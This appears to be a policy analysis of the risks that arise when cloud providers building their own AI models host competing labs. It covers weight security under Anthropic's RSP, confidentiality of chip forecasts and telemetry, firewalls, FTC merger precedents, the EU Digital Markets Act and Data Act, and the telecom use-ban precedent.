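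Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, inferred from Claude's availability in many cloud regions that its weights were in ordinary data centres. He argued that an executive at one of the three cloud companies hosting the weights could order an espionage team to take them, and that unlimited physical access would make this fairly easy. He thought it about 50% likely that at least one of the three had a team capable of this, and about 6% likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and didn't think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless.

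Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May update dealt with the post's concerns.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the threat was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such theft unless AI became far more capable. He read "insider" as including people at partner companies with authorised access. Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read it that way, and that this reading would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from perhaps 50–100 to 2,000–3,000.

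Karnofsky disputed the larger number because he didn't think thousands of people at the partners were authorised to access the weights. But this weakened his case, because if sophisticated insiders are only those with authorised access, the exclusion doesn't cover an executive who controls the building but has no such permission. Karnofsky said he didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems instead of access to weights, and that he would push for a clarification.

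RAND's report doesn't settle who counts as an insider either. A commenter who searched it found that SL3 aims to reduce "insider threats (e.g., company employees)", which could include other people, but that nearly every other passage on insiders mentions only employees.

Habryka seems to have been right that the policy's wording didn't clearly exclude a cloud provider, but that doesn't show that a provider could actually take the weights. He inferred the weakness from general knowledge of data centres, and Anthropic gave no technical details that would let outsiders check its assurance. Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the same machines but lacked authorised access would find it quite hard to copy the weights, though he said he wasn't confident.

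Weak security might slow the race, as another commenter suggested, because a lab would hesitate to spend $100 billion on a model that competitors could steal. But in the simplest racing model, a theft that lets a trailing lab catch up also makes the leading lab take fewer precautions, so the overall effect could easily be bad.

Anthropic has since replaced the policy, which Habryka called "obviously unworkable" in a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version still commits Anthropic to at least ASL-3 protections once its models reach certain thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. So it still matters whether those protections have to work against the companies that own the machines.

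## Can contracts and internal firewalls keep the information apart?

Contracts and internal firewalls can probably keep a tenant's code, data and training methods away from the team that builds the provider's own models. They protect the tenant's growth plans much less well, because the people who build data centres and approve budgets have to know those plans. Standard cloud terms protect a customer's files far better than its telemetry. AI labs negotiate their own contracts, but the terms on this point aren't public.

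### What the standard terms protect

Google, Amazon and Microsoft publish standard agreements for their cloud services. A lab that spends billions will have negotiated stricter terms, but the standard ones are what a provider offers customers who don't negotiate.

A contract first has to define what is confidential. Google Cloud treats as confidential anything a customer discloses that is marked confidential or "would normally under the circumstances be considered confidential information". Microsoft's customer agreement, in a copy from about 2023, similarly covers what a reasonable person would understand to be confidential. A lab's forecast of its chip needs should qualify under either definition.

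The main agreement of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is more one-sided because its confidentiality clause binds only the customer. AWS treats the content of its negotiations with a customer as its own confidential information, but doesn't promise to keep what the customer reveals in them confidential. A lab would need a separate non-disclosure agreement before sharing a forecast, and any large customer presumably has one.

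Contracts also limit what a cloud provider may use the information for. AWS promises not to use a customer's content "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or to comply with the law. Its definition of content includes the results a customer computes, so it should cover a finished model's weights as well as the training data. Google's definition of customer data also includes these results. Microsoft allows itself to use confidential information "only for purposes of the parties' business relationship", which is a looser limit if that relationship includes developing models together.

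All three companies make an exception for suggestions. AWS customers assign Amazon the rights to any improvements they propose, Google may use feedback without restriction, and Microsoft doesn't treat volunteered comments about its products as confidential. This is harmless for most customers. But a lab that helps design a chip might ask for more memory because its next model architecture needs it, and under the standard terms the provider could use that request however it liked.

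### Is telemetry protected?

Telemetry mostly falls outside the definition of customer data. In its April 2026 privacy notice, Google Cloud puts usage, operational status and performance metrics in a separate category called Service Data. Google may use this data to improve its services and analyse its business operations, and may combine it with information from its other products. It keeps most types for up to 180 days, long enough to cover an entire 90-day training run.

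However, the notice covers only personal information. A record of a named engineer logging in is Service Data, but the power draw of a rack of chips probably isn't, so the notice neither allows nor forbids Google to use it. The general confidentiality clause may not help either, because it protects what one party "discloses" to the other, and it is debatable whether a tenant discloses a power reading that the provider took itself.

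A version of AWS's customer agreement filed with the SEC in 2017 had a clause on "Service Attributes", which AWS could process for purposes such as billing, administration and support. The June 2026 agreement has no such clause. AWS's promise about content probably doesn't cover telemetry, because customers don't upload telemetry or produce it as a result of their computations.

| | Google Cloud | AWS | Microsoft |
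|---|---|---|---|
| Code, training data and weights | Use limited by data-processing terms | Use limited to running the service and obeying the law | Use limited by data-processing terms |
| A forecast given in negotiations | Confidential | No promise in the main agreement | Confidential for five years, except what staff remember |
| Telemetry | Partly Service Data, with broad permitted uses | Not addressed in the main agreement | Outside the definition of customer data |
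| Usual limit on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Main exceptions to that limit | Infringement of intellectual property, including trade secrets | Few, mostly where the law forbids a limit | Breaches of confidentiality that don't involve customer data, and wilful misconduct |

A tenant can close the gap by naming telemetry in its contract and listing what the provider may do with it. Google already offers some customers a Service Data Addendum, which replaces its usual list of purposes with a different one. A negotiated contract is also more stable than standard terms. Google Cloud's change log lists four sets of updates to its service terms between 22 April and 8 June 2026, and AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version.

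### Controls on the provider's staff

A limit on purpose only works if the provider's employees respect it, so a careful contract adds controls on who can see what.

With access approval, the provider's engineers must get the customer's permission before they open its data, and a log records each request. Google and Microsoft both sell this feature. It protects well against a curious employee, but it covers only the customer's content, not the telemetry that operations staff read as part of their job.

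A tenant can also keep the encryption keys for its stored data on a system the provider doesn't control. This protects the stored files, but the tenant also needs confidential computing to protect the data during the training run.

A firewall is a set of restrictions on the provider's employees. The provider lists those who may receive the tenant's information and gives them separate computer systems, and sometimes a separate building. It forbids them to discuss the tenant with anyone who works on competing products. A strict firewall also bars them from joining the team that works on those products for a period after they leave the list.

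Someone then has to check that all this happens. Microsoft's general terms let Microsoft check a customer's compliance on 30 days' notice, either itself or through an independent auditor, but give the customer no similar right to check whether Microsoft kept the customer's secrets. An AI lab renting compute would want that right, and would need to use an outside auditor, because a provider won't let a competitor's employees look through its model team's files. The auditor could read the access logs and interview staff, then tell the lab only whether the provider had complied.

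### One forecast, step by step

Suppose a lab tells its provider that it needs 400,000 more accelerators next year, half of them in a single cluster that must be ready by September. This is some of the most useful information a competitor could have, since it suggests the size and timing of the lab's next big training run. The provider can't build the capacity without passing on at least part of this information.

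| Who in the provider | What they must do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Account team | Negotiate the contract | The whole forecast |
| Capacity planners | Choose sites and dates | Chips, network and deadlines, but not what the tenant will train |
| Power and construction staff | Order equipment and land | Megawatts per site, without the tenant's name |
| Chip buyers | Place orders with manufacturers | Total chips of each type for all customers |
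| Finance staff and senior executives | Approve the spending | The total cost, and how much of it depends on one customer |
| The provider's own model team | Plan its research | Only how many chips it will get itself |

The firewall has to separate the model team from every group above it in the table. Most of these groups have little reason to talk to model researchers, so the rule barely disrupts the provider's work. It is harder to apply to whoever divides scarce chips between customers and the company's own researchers. That person has to hear from both sides, and could easily reveal a customer's plans when explaining to a research director why a cluster isn't available in September.

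Even if that person is discreet, the model team may be able to work out the forecast by subtraction. Suppose the provider expects a million new accelerators, with 250,000 going to the model team, 350,000 to smaller customers and the remaining 400,000 to the large tenant. If the model team knows the total and can guess the smaller customers' share to within 10%, it can estimate the large tenant's order to within 35,000 chips, or about 9%. If the tenant had ordered only 20,000, the same error would be bigger than the order. Combining customers' figures therefore hides small tenants' orders much better than those of very large tenants, such as the labs in these deals.

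The tenant could deliberately overstate its forecast, or reserve capacity without giving a reason. But it has to pay for what it reserves, and a provider that builds for a false forecast may not deliver what the tenant needs.

### Firewalls that regulators ordered

US regulators have ordered this kind of separation when a supplier bought a company that competed with one of its customers. The closest parallel is Broadcom's purchase of Brocade, which the FTC (2017) allowed with conditions. Brocade and Cisco both made fibre channel switches, which connect servers to storage in data centres, and Broadcom supplied Cisco with custom chips for them. Broadcom therefore knew a good deal about Cisco, much as a cloud provider that also builds AI models does about competing labs that use its servers.

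According to the FTC, Broadcom could have used Cisco's information to exercise market power or to coordinate with Cisco, leading to higher prices or less innovation. The FTC ordered Broadcom to use the information only to design, make and sell chips for Cisco, and to give the group doing this work separate facilities and a separate computer system open only to authorised people. It also appointed a monitor for five years, with an option to extend.

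When the FTC approved the final order, it said that the firewall "effectively addresses the potential for competitive harm". That was a prediction, since the firewall had barely begun to operate. There seems to be no public evaluation of how it worked afterwards. An absence of reported breaches is mildly encouraging, but we would also expect that if breaches were hard to notice.

In the other case, Northrop Grumman bought the rocket maker Orbital ATK for $7.8 billion in 2018. Northrop was one of four companies able to supply missile systems to the US government, and Orbital was one of two US makers of the solid rocket motors these systems use (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Northrop and Boeing were competing to build a new intercontinental missile, and the plan had been for Orbital to supply both, according to *Acquisition of Orbital ATK Approved, Company Renamed Northrop Grumman Innovation Systems*.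 The purchase meant that Boeing would depend on its competitor for a crucial part.

The FTC (2018) required Northrop to put a firewall around the motor business and to sell motors to competitors on non-discriminatory terms. The order lasts 20 years, and the Defense Department appoints a compliance officer. The department buys the missiles, so it has the expertise to spot unfair treatment and a strong interest in doing so. An AI lab's customers have no comparable way to see what happens inside a data centre.

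The Northrop case shows that a firewall doesn't settle whether a customer can safely depend on its competitor. Boeing withdrew from the missile competition in July 2019, complaining that owning the motor maker gave Northrop an unfair advantage, and Northrop won the contract the next year as the only bidder. The FTC began investigating Northrop's compliance in October 2019, ten months after it approved the final order, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Northrop CEO says company complying with FTC order mandating competition* (2022). In July 2022 Northrop's chief executive was still denying that the company had broken the order. The investigation doesn't establish that it had, and may have concerned the supply of motors rather than the firewall.

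In January 2017 the FTC published a study of the merger remedies it ordered from 2006 to 2012. It judged that more than 80% of the 50 orders it examined most closely had maintained or restored competition. It also judged the remedies successful in all of the few vertical mergers, those between a supplier and a customer. This is modest support for firewalls, because most of the orders required a company to sell a business, which is a much cleaner separation. The FTC was also judging whether markets stayed competitive, and they can stay competitive even if some secrets cross a firewall.

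A cloud provider would also find Broadcom's arrangement harder to copy. A separate group at Broadcom could design Cisco's chips in its own offices, whereas the technicians in a shared data centre look after every customer's machines. A site that serves only one lab, such as Colossus 1, is easier to separate because it can have its own operations staff.

### Executives above the firewall

A firewall separates colleagues who all report to the same chief executive, who approves the data centre budget and also decides how hard to push the company's own models. Anthropic provides about a third of SpaceX's revenue, and Elon Musk has discussed the lease in public, so he surely knows how much compute Anthropic rents.

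A provider can still limit what its executives receive. Executives don't need to know a tenant's training methods to approve a building, so a contract could bar them from seeing those methods. Finance staff could present several customers' orders as one total. A manager with no role in model development could decide who gets the newest chips, and an outside monitor could review the decision.

Contracts and internal firewalls should protect technical secrets fairly well. They are much less effective for information about scale and timing, because a chief executive who knows that a tenant wants twice as many chips by September will probably let that influence the company's own schedule, perhaps without meaning to. Confidential computing has nearly the same weakness, so adding it doesn't solve the problem.

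### What people remember

Employees can't forget what they have learned, and Microsoft's standard terms allow for this. Neither party has to restrict the work assignments of people who have seen the other's confidential information. Those people can use what remains in their "unaided memories" to develop products without creating liability under the agreement or trade secret law. In return, each party agrees to be careful about what it discloses.

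Such clauses protect a company from being sued whenever an engineer changes projects. But for an AI lab, this one would undo much of the firewall. A chip forecast can be a single number and a date, which anyone could remember, and the most valuable lesson from a failed experiment may fit in one sentence. The problem would be worse in the kind of partnership FTC staff described, where engineers spend most of their time at the other company.

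A lab can ask the provider to delete the clause and add a cooling-off period, during which anyone who has worked on the lab's account can't join the provider's model team. After a year, most of the forecasts those people had seen would be worthless. The delay would protect training methods less, because they may stay useful for longer. It would also stop the provider from moving some of its best engineers to its model team during that time, though the provider might accept this for a customer spending $10 billion a year.

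### Proof and damages

A tenant will rarely be able to prove that a provider used the tenant's forecast to time a release. A better contract would make it a breach for the forecast to reach the provider's model team, whether or not anyone used it. An auditor could then look for a file in the wrong folder or a person with access who isn't on the approved list, without having to work out anyone's motives. Conversations leave no such trace, so detection would be more likely than before but still unlikely.

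Damages also have to be large enough to make up for undetected breaches. If a provider would gain $1 billion from misuse and has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $20 billion to make misuse unprofitable. This ignores any harm to the provider's reputation and to the value of any shares it owns in the tenant.

Cloud contracts usually limit damages to 12 months' fees. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon averages about $11 billion a year, so a limit of that kind would still allow an enormous award. The bigger obstacle is that contracts exclude some types of loss. AWS's standard terms exclude lost profits and the value of the customer's content, which would leave a lab whose secrets had leaked with little to claim. Google and Microsoft also exclude lost profits, but with exceptions for some of the cases that matter most here, such as infringement of trade secrets.

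Compensation may also come too late. A dispute could easily last two years, by which time both companies would have released several more models. All three agreements allow for a court order to stop some kinds of misuse, and an order could come much faster. It might keep a stolen file out of a product, but it can't make executives forget what they have learned about a competitor's schedule.

The parties could agree on a remedy that takes effect sooner, such as releasing the tenant from its minimum payments after a confirmed breach. For Amazon, that would put up to $110 billion at risk, a far stronger deterrent than a year's fees. But this would work only if the tenant could leave, and while chips are scarce the tenant might not find enough capacity elsewhere.

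### What the public knows about the labs' own contracts

None of the published accounts of these deals describes a firewall in any detail. The terms Microsoft and OpenAI announced don't specify which Microsoft employees may see OpenAI's work, and SpaceX has kept its contracts with Anthropic private.

The FTC's study redacts many of the terms of the three partnerships it covers. Except where the law requires such protections, outsiders therefore can't tell whether a lab's contract requires a cooling-off period, an independent auditor or even a list of approved staff. Anthropic has had the bargaining power to demand all three, because four competing providers have been bidding for its business.

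## What does the law require of a provider that competes with its tenants?

The law forbids a provider from stealing a tenant's secrets or breaking its promises to the tenant. But no rule now in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom specifically stops a cloud company from using what it learns about a tenant's growth or timing to plan its own AI work. Article 6(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) comes closest. It bans the largest platforms from using their business customers' data to compete with them, but as of early December 2026 it didn't yet apply to any cloud service. US telephone companies have had to follow a similar rule since 1996.

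### Trade secrets

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court over the misuse of its trade secrets. It covers almost any business or technical information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights, training code and unpublished methods should easily qualify, and a forecast of chip orders probably does too.

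A provider breaks trade secret law if it acquires a secret by improper means, or uses one without consent when it knew it had a duty to limit that use. Improper means can be quite mild. In 1969 two photographers, hired by someone they wouldn't name, flew over a chemical plant DuPont was building in Texas and took 16 pictures of equipment that had no roof over it yet. They hadn't trespassed, but a federal appeals court held that DuPont could sue, because the company couldn't reasonably have been expected to cover a whole building site.

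A provider reading its own electricity meter is in a much stronger position than those photographers, because it needs the reading to run the building. The tenant would have to show that the provider had a duty not to use the reading for anything else, and that duty would normally come from the contract. A court would also have to accept that a measurement the provider took itself contains the tenant's secret. Trade-secret law therefore mostly strengthens a promise that the tenant must first negotiate. It may add nothing if the tenant has signed terms that let the provider's staff use whatever they remember.

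The statute gives a tenant better remedies than a typical cloud contract does. A court can order the provider to stop misusing the secret, award the tenant's losses and the provider's gains, and add up to twice that amount if the misuse was wilful and malicious. But the tenant has to prove that the provider used the secret. The statute also prevents courts from blocking someone's new job merely because of what they know, so a lab that wants a cooling-off period has to get it by contract.

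### Antitrust law and the FTC Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An exchange of information between competitors can be such an agreement, but courts usually weigh its effects case by case. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), which concerned oil companies that shared salary data, a federal appeals court considered how concentrated the market was and whether the data were current, specific and hidden from the public. All these factors seem to count against sharing a frontier lab's chip forecast with a competing provider, but the provider has a strong reason to receive it, because it can't build the data centre without it.

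Antitrust law is also aimed at a different harm, reduced competition. It would apply most naturally if a provider used a tenant's forecast to coordinate prices with other cloud providers. A provider that speeds up its own model after learning that a tenant is about to train a large one is competing harder. The Sherman Act offers little basis for challenging that, even if it makes the race more dangerous.

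Section 1 of the Sherman Act also requires an agreement, and a provider that quietly misuses data is acting alone. Section 2 covers companies acting alone, but only if they have monopoly power or a dangerous probability of gaining it. Either would be hard to show while Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are all renting capacity to the same tenant.

Section 5 of the FTC Act is broader than the Sherman Act. It prohibits deceptive practices and "unfair methods of competition", which can include conduct by a single company that doesn't violate the Sherman Act. A provider that promised a firewall and then ignored it might be liable for deception. In January 2024 FTC staff warned companies selling access to AI models that they could infer a business customer's scale and growth from its usage, and that misusing such data could harm competition. The warning describes a problem very close to that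 of telemetry, but no court seems to have tested the theory. The FTC's firewall orders were conditions of particular mergers, so they don't impose a general requirement on providers.

US enforcers have taken few public steps on this problem since the FTC published its partnership study in January 2025. In the Google search case, the Justice Department first asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but in March 2025 it dropped that demand and asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments. The FTC has also been investigating Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses, but press accounts mostly concern licensing and bundling. There seems to be no public case accusing a provider of misusing an AI tenant's information.

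One possible remedy is to make a provider wait before using its tenants' data, as a proposed settlement in another industry would. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the Justice Department accused it of using competing landlords' private data to do so. Under the terms the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage could train its models on such data only if the data was at least 12 months old. A year's delay would make most compute forecasts useless to a competitor, but some training methods would still be valuable.

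### The European ban on using customers' data

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on them to reach customers. Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from using non-public data "in competition with business users" if those users generated or provided the data while using its service (official text, EUR-Lex). The ban also covers aggregated data and data that can be inferred from the users' commercial activities.

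This is much wider than the definition of customer data in a standard cloud contract. It covers data that a tenant generates without disclosing anything, which would probably include the power draw of a training run, the number of chips rented and the growth of a lab's serving traffic.

The DMA's recitals, explanatory passages that help courts interpret it, support this reading. In the version published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, recital 46 applies the ban to the whole gatekeeper, not only the unit that competes with the customer. The ban would therefore cover an executive who oversees both the cloud and the models, even if a firewall separated the teams below. Recital 48 confirms that the ban covers data that business users generate by using a cloud service. It still allows the gatekeeper to use aggregated data for supporting services such as analytics, an exception that a provider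 might try to interpret too broadly.

Article 6(2) restricts how a gatekeeper uses data, so a provider could still collect telemetry to run its machines. The article has no exception for consent, unlike the DMA's rule on combining personal data, and this could cause problems for partnerships in which a lab lets its provider train models on the lab's outputs. The companies might answer that the lab supplied the outputs under a separate research licence and not "in the context of" using the cloud, but the text doesn't settle whether that argument would work.

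Breaches would still be hard to prove, though Article 8 of the DMA helps by requiring gatekeepers to demonstrate that they comply. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. Amazon's sales in 2024 were $638 billion, so a first breach could in theory cost it about $64 billion. A fine that size would deter a $1 billion gain even if only one breach in 60 were detected. In practice the Commission has been far more lenient. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA (InternetUA, *ЄС запровадить жорсткі правила для хмарних сервісів Microsoft та Amazon*, 2026).

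### Does the ban apply to any cloud service yet?

The obligations cover only the services that the Commission lists in a designation decision. It has listed Amazon's marketplace, so Article 6(2) protects the independent sellers there, but that protection doesn't extend to Amazon's cloud. The DMA can cover cloud computing, but the Commission had not listed any cloud service when the research centre CGC (2026) held a meeting on the subject in April.

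The Commission opened three investigations in November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Two concern whether AWS and Microsoft Azure should be designated even though they don't meet the DMA's numerical thresholds. The third concerns whether the existing obligations suit cloud computing. On 25 June 2026 the Commission told both companies that its preliminary view was that AWS and Azure should be designated, citing high switching costs, years of market leadership and the growing importance of AI tools and partnerships. If it confirms this view, the companies will have six months to comply (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026).

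*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the final decision was planned for November but could be delayed. It was delayed, and *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) notes that the Commission had still announced nothing on 6 December, when two unnamed sources told Reuters that the designations were coming. Even a December decision wouldn't take full effect until June 2027.

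Amazon and Microsoft may also challenge it in court. ICLE, a US research centre that is often sceptical of antitrust intervention, argues that the Commission has confused size with gatekeeping. These would be the first designations to rest entirely on qualitative criteria, and ICLE says the Commission must prove that each service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers. This is a serious objection, since a company that rents out servers doesn't usually connect its tenants with customers. The Commission's case is easier to make for the platforms on which Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a policy paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, suggests designating such marketplaces as a separate service, possibly alongside the cloud. Designating only the marketplaces would protect data about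 which models customers choose, but it might not cover the training clusters.

Designation would leave other gaps for AI labs. Neither Google Cloud nor SpaceX is under investigation, so designation would cover at most two of Anthropic's four large providers that build competing models. InternetUA reports that Microsoft has complained about Google Cloud being left out.

The DMA also applies to services offered to business users established in the EU, or to end users there. Anthropic is a US company that trains on Amazon's machines in Indiana. It could argue that the DMA covers its use of those machines because it has European customers, especially if the same model serves customers on both continents, but nobody has tested this argument. The ban would much more clearly protect a European lab that rents from AWS.

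### Switching rights in Europe and Britain

The EU's Data Act has applied to cloud services since September 2025 and doesn't depend on designation. Providers can require at most two months' notice before a customer starts switching to another provider. The move should then normally take at most 30 days, or up to seven months if that is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge customers for switching, including for moving their data out.

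For a frontier lab, the exceptions to the Data Act's ban on switching charges may matter more than the ban itself. Early termination penalties don't count as switching charges, so a lab could move its data for free and still owe billions under its minimum commitment. The ban also doesn't apply to services built mainly for one customer and not sold from the provider's standard catalogue. A dedicated training cluster might well be such a service.

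Under another part of the Data Act, a company that holds data from a connected product, such as a tractor or an industrial machine, may not use it to gain insights into the user's economic situation or production methods that could undermine the user's commercial position. A lab would want almost exactly this protection for its telemetry. But the definition of a connected product excludes equipment whose main function is processing data for anyone other than its user, which rules out most cloud servers. A lab that leases a whole European data centre could argue that it is the user, though this would be a new use of the law.

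In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of cloud services in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the infrastructure market, that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year, and that switching barriers and Microsoft's software licences were harming competition. It recommended considering "strategic market status" for both companies, which would let the CMA write specific rules for their conduct. The CMA found no comparable problem with discounts for committed spending, the kind of commitment that ties labs to their providers. Its investigation didn't focus on how providers use what they learn about their customers, so a ban on such use would need new work.

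### The telephone precedent

US telephone companies had the same conflict of interest decades before cloud providers did. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition, but the new companies had to work with the established ones on tasks such as connecting calls and transferring customers' numbers. An established company would therefore learn about its competitors' business by cooperating with them.

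Under Section 222(b) of the Communications Act, added in 1996, a carrier that receives proprietary information from another carrier in order to provide a telecommunications service "shall use such information only for such purpose" and may not use it for its own marketing. This applies even if the receiving carrier isn't dominant and the other carrier hasn't negotiated a confidentiality clause.

The best-known dispute began when cable companies started selling telephone service. A customer who switched from Verizon to Comcast could keep the same number, but Comcast first had to ask Verizon to transfer it. Verizon used these requests to identify customers who were about to leave, and offered them discounts and gift cards to stay. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this violated section 222(b). Verizon argued that the section covered only information it received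 to provide its own service, and that Comcast would be serving the customer. A federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision in 2009.

Verizon's misuse was easy to detect because it mailed letters to customers who had decided to leave. If a cloud provider brings forward a training run because of a tenant's confidential information, outsiders see no similar sign of misuse. The telecoms example therefore shows that a ban on use can work when misuse leaves visible results, but it is weaker evidence for cases where misuse is hidden.

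### What an equivalent for compute would cover

A compute version of section 222(b) could limit a provider's use of information about a tenant's workloads to supplying, billing for and securing the tenant's compute, or complying with the law. It would need more detail than the original in several places.

| | Section 222(b) | DMA Article 6(2) | A rule for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any telecommunications carrier | Designated gatekeepers | Any large provider that also develops frontier models |
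| Information covered | Proprietary information received from another carrier | Non-public data that business users provide or generate | Forecasts, telemetry, code, data and anything inferred from them |
| Forbidden use | Anything beyond the original purpose, including marketing | Competing with the business user | Planning, training or timing the provider's own models |
| Combined figures | Not addressed | Covered, with room for supporting services | Covered when one tenant's share can be worked out |
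| Joint research | Not addressed | No consent exception | Allowed under a separate written licence |

The information needs a broad definition because a provider measures much of it directly instead of receiving it from tenants. The entry on combined figures is there because a model team could estimate a very large tenant's orders by subtraction. An exception for joint research would allow chip design partnerships to continue, provided the lab had clearly agreed to how the designers could use its requests.

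A legislator could also require the provider to log who had received a tenant's forecast, so that an outside auditor could check.

### Bans, separation or contract

The case for a use ban is that it would burden an honest provider very little. The provider could still build data centres, design chips and run its own AI lab, and most large providers already claim to keep customers' information separate. A ban would also protect smaller tenants such as Reflection, which lack Anthropic's bargaining power. But like a contract, it would be hard to enforce.

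Mandatory separation is meant to remove the conflict itself. Lina Khan's *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), written before she chaired the FTC, makes the general case for separation. It argues that US law had long kept railways, banks and telephone companies out of certain businesses that competed with their customers, partly because a structural rule is easier to police than a ban on particular conduct. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes separating layers of the AI industry, such as cloud computing and models.

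Telecoms regulators have tried several degrees of separation between a company's network and its other businesses. In 1980 the FCC required AT&T to sell data processing through a separate subsidiary. Six years later it decided that this cost more than it was worth, and moved to rules on access and information instead. Britain moved towards greater separation in 2017, when BT agreed to make Openreach, which runs the network that BT's competitors also use, a legally separate company with its own board. Competitors can discuss large investments with Openreach in confidence, before BT hears of them. A compute provider could treat a lab's chip forecast similarly. But BT still owns Openreach and sets its overall budget, so Openreach has to share some information with BT.

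Full separation would be much more disruptive in AI. Google would have to split its models from its cloud and decide which side kept the TPU designers. SpaceX would have had to give up Grok before it could lease Colossus 1, and might have left the chips idle instead. Separation could also make the race more crowded, since a model team spun out of a cloud company would become another independent lab that needs compute. It would better protect tenants' information, especially about timing, but without any documented misuse, that benefit seems too small to justify these drawbacks.

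The argument for leaving confidentiality to contract is strong for trade secrets, because their loss mainly harms the lab. The parties are among the richest companies in the world and know their own secrets best, and a lab may sensibly trade some confidentiality for cheaper chips. The argument is weaker for race dynamics, because if a leak leads two labs to cut corners, people who never signed the contract share the risk.

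A use ban with records and an outside auditor looks like the best first step, but it wouldn't help with dependence, because a provider could obey it and still give its own researchers every new chip first. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung paper proposes borrowing another telecoms remedy, "equivalence of access", which would require a gatekeeper to offer independent companies terms no worse than its own applications get. The DMA's duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. The paper suggests either amending that duty or reaching a similar result through Article 6(6). Amendment looks safer, because Article 6(6) only protects end users' ability to switch between applications.

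### When a government wants the data

A provider may also have to give a tenant's information to a government. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud companies subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" even if it is stored abroad. Investigators generally need a warrant for the contents of a customer's files, but can get many account records with a lesser order. The Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt what they hand over. If only the tenant has the keys, the provider can produce the files only in encrypted form, but its billing records and telemetry would still be readable.

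Government access to a tenant's data differs from a leak to a competitor, because the provider's model team has no right to see what the government asked for. Under 2017 Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should seek a business's data from the business itself, rather than from its cloud provider, when practical. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with European law. A US provider with European data centres could therefore face contradictory obligations.

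### Data centres in the Gulf

In some US labs' Gulf projects, the competitor involved has unusually close ties to the government. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati company that has developed the Jais language models, is to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. In November 2025 xAI, since merged into SpaceX, announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Humain, a state-owned company that develops the ALLaM models. SpaceX would then be a tenant of a competitor as well as a landlord to one.

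If OpenAI and Oracle run the servers in Abu Dhabi, G42 should see about what the owner of any leased building would see, such as electricity use and the construction schedule. That would protect OpenAI's methods fairly well from G42's engineers, but less well from the state, which controls physical access and could change the law. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let some data centres operate under a foreign country's legal system, rather like embassies. Such a law could limit what a Saudi court may demand, but only if the host government honoured it.

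The strongest conditions on these projects come from US export controls. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. It didn't publish the detailed terms. A rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed model weights and required protection for weights stored abroad, but the department announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

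These controls aim mainly to keep advanced chips, and the computing power they provide, away from China. The guards, inspections and customer checks also benefit the tenant, because they make the site harder for a thief to enter. But a host could follow every rule about diverting chips and still tell its own model team when a US lab had started a large run. Unless the unpublished terms cover this, the lab has to rely on its contract. The US government has more leverage than the lab because it can refuse the next shipment of chips, and it could make a ban on passing such information to the host's model team a condition of the licence.

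## Could providers help verify limits on training?

Providers could help check some limits on training, mainly limits on how many chips a lab uses and when it starts a very large run. They could do this with the same records that tenants worry about. But most of the limits that AI companies proposed in November and December 2026 concern what a model can do or what a lab uses it for, and a provider can't learn either from power readings. A provider that competes with the lab would also be a poor inspector, though it could pass its records to a neutral party.

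### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues, who want regulators to be able to use providers' records, compare providers to banks, which identify their customers, keep records and refuse some transactions on a government's behalf. They propose four roles:

| Role | What the provider would do | How feasible it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models and data from thieves | Adequate against opportunists, not against well-funded experts |
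| Keeping records | Store who used which chips, and for how long | Providers already did it |
| Verifying | Check who a customer is and whether its chip use matches what it declared | Likely feasible for identity, scale and telling large training runs from serving; impossible for details of the code or data |
| Enforcing | Slow or cut off a customer that breaks the rules | Feasible for a whole account, not for a single model |

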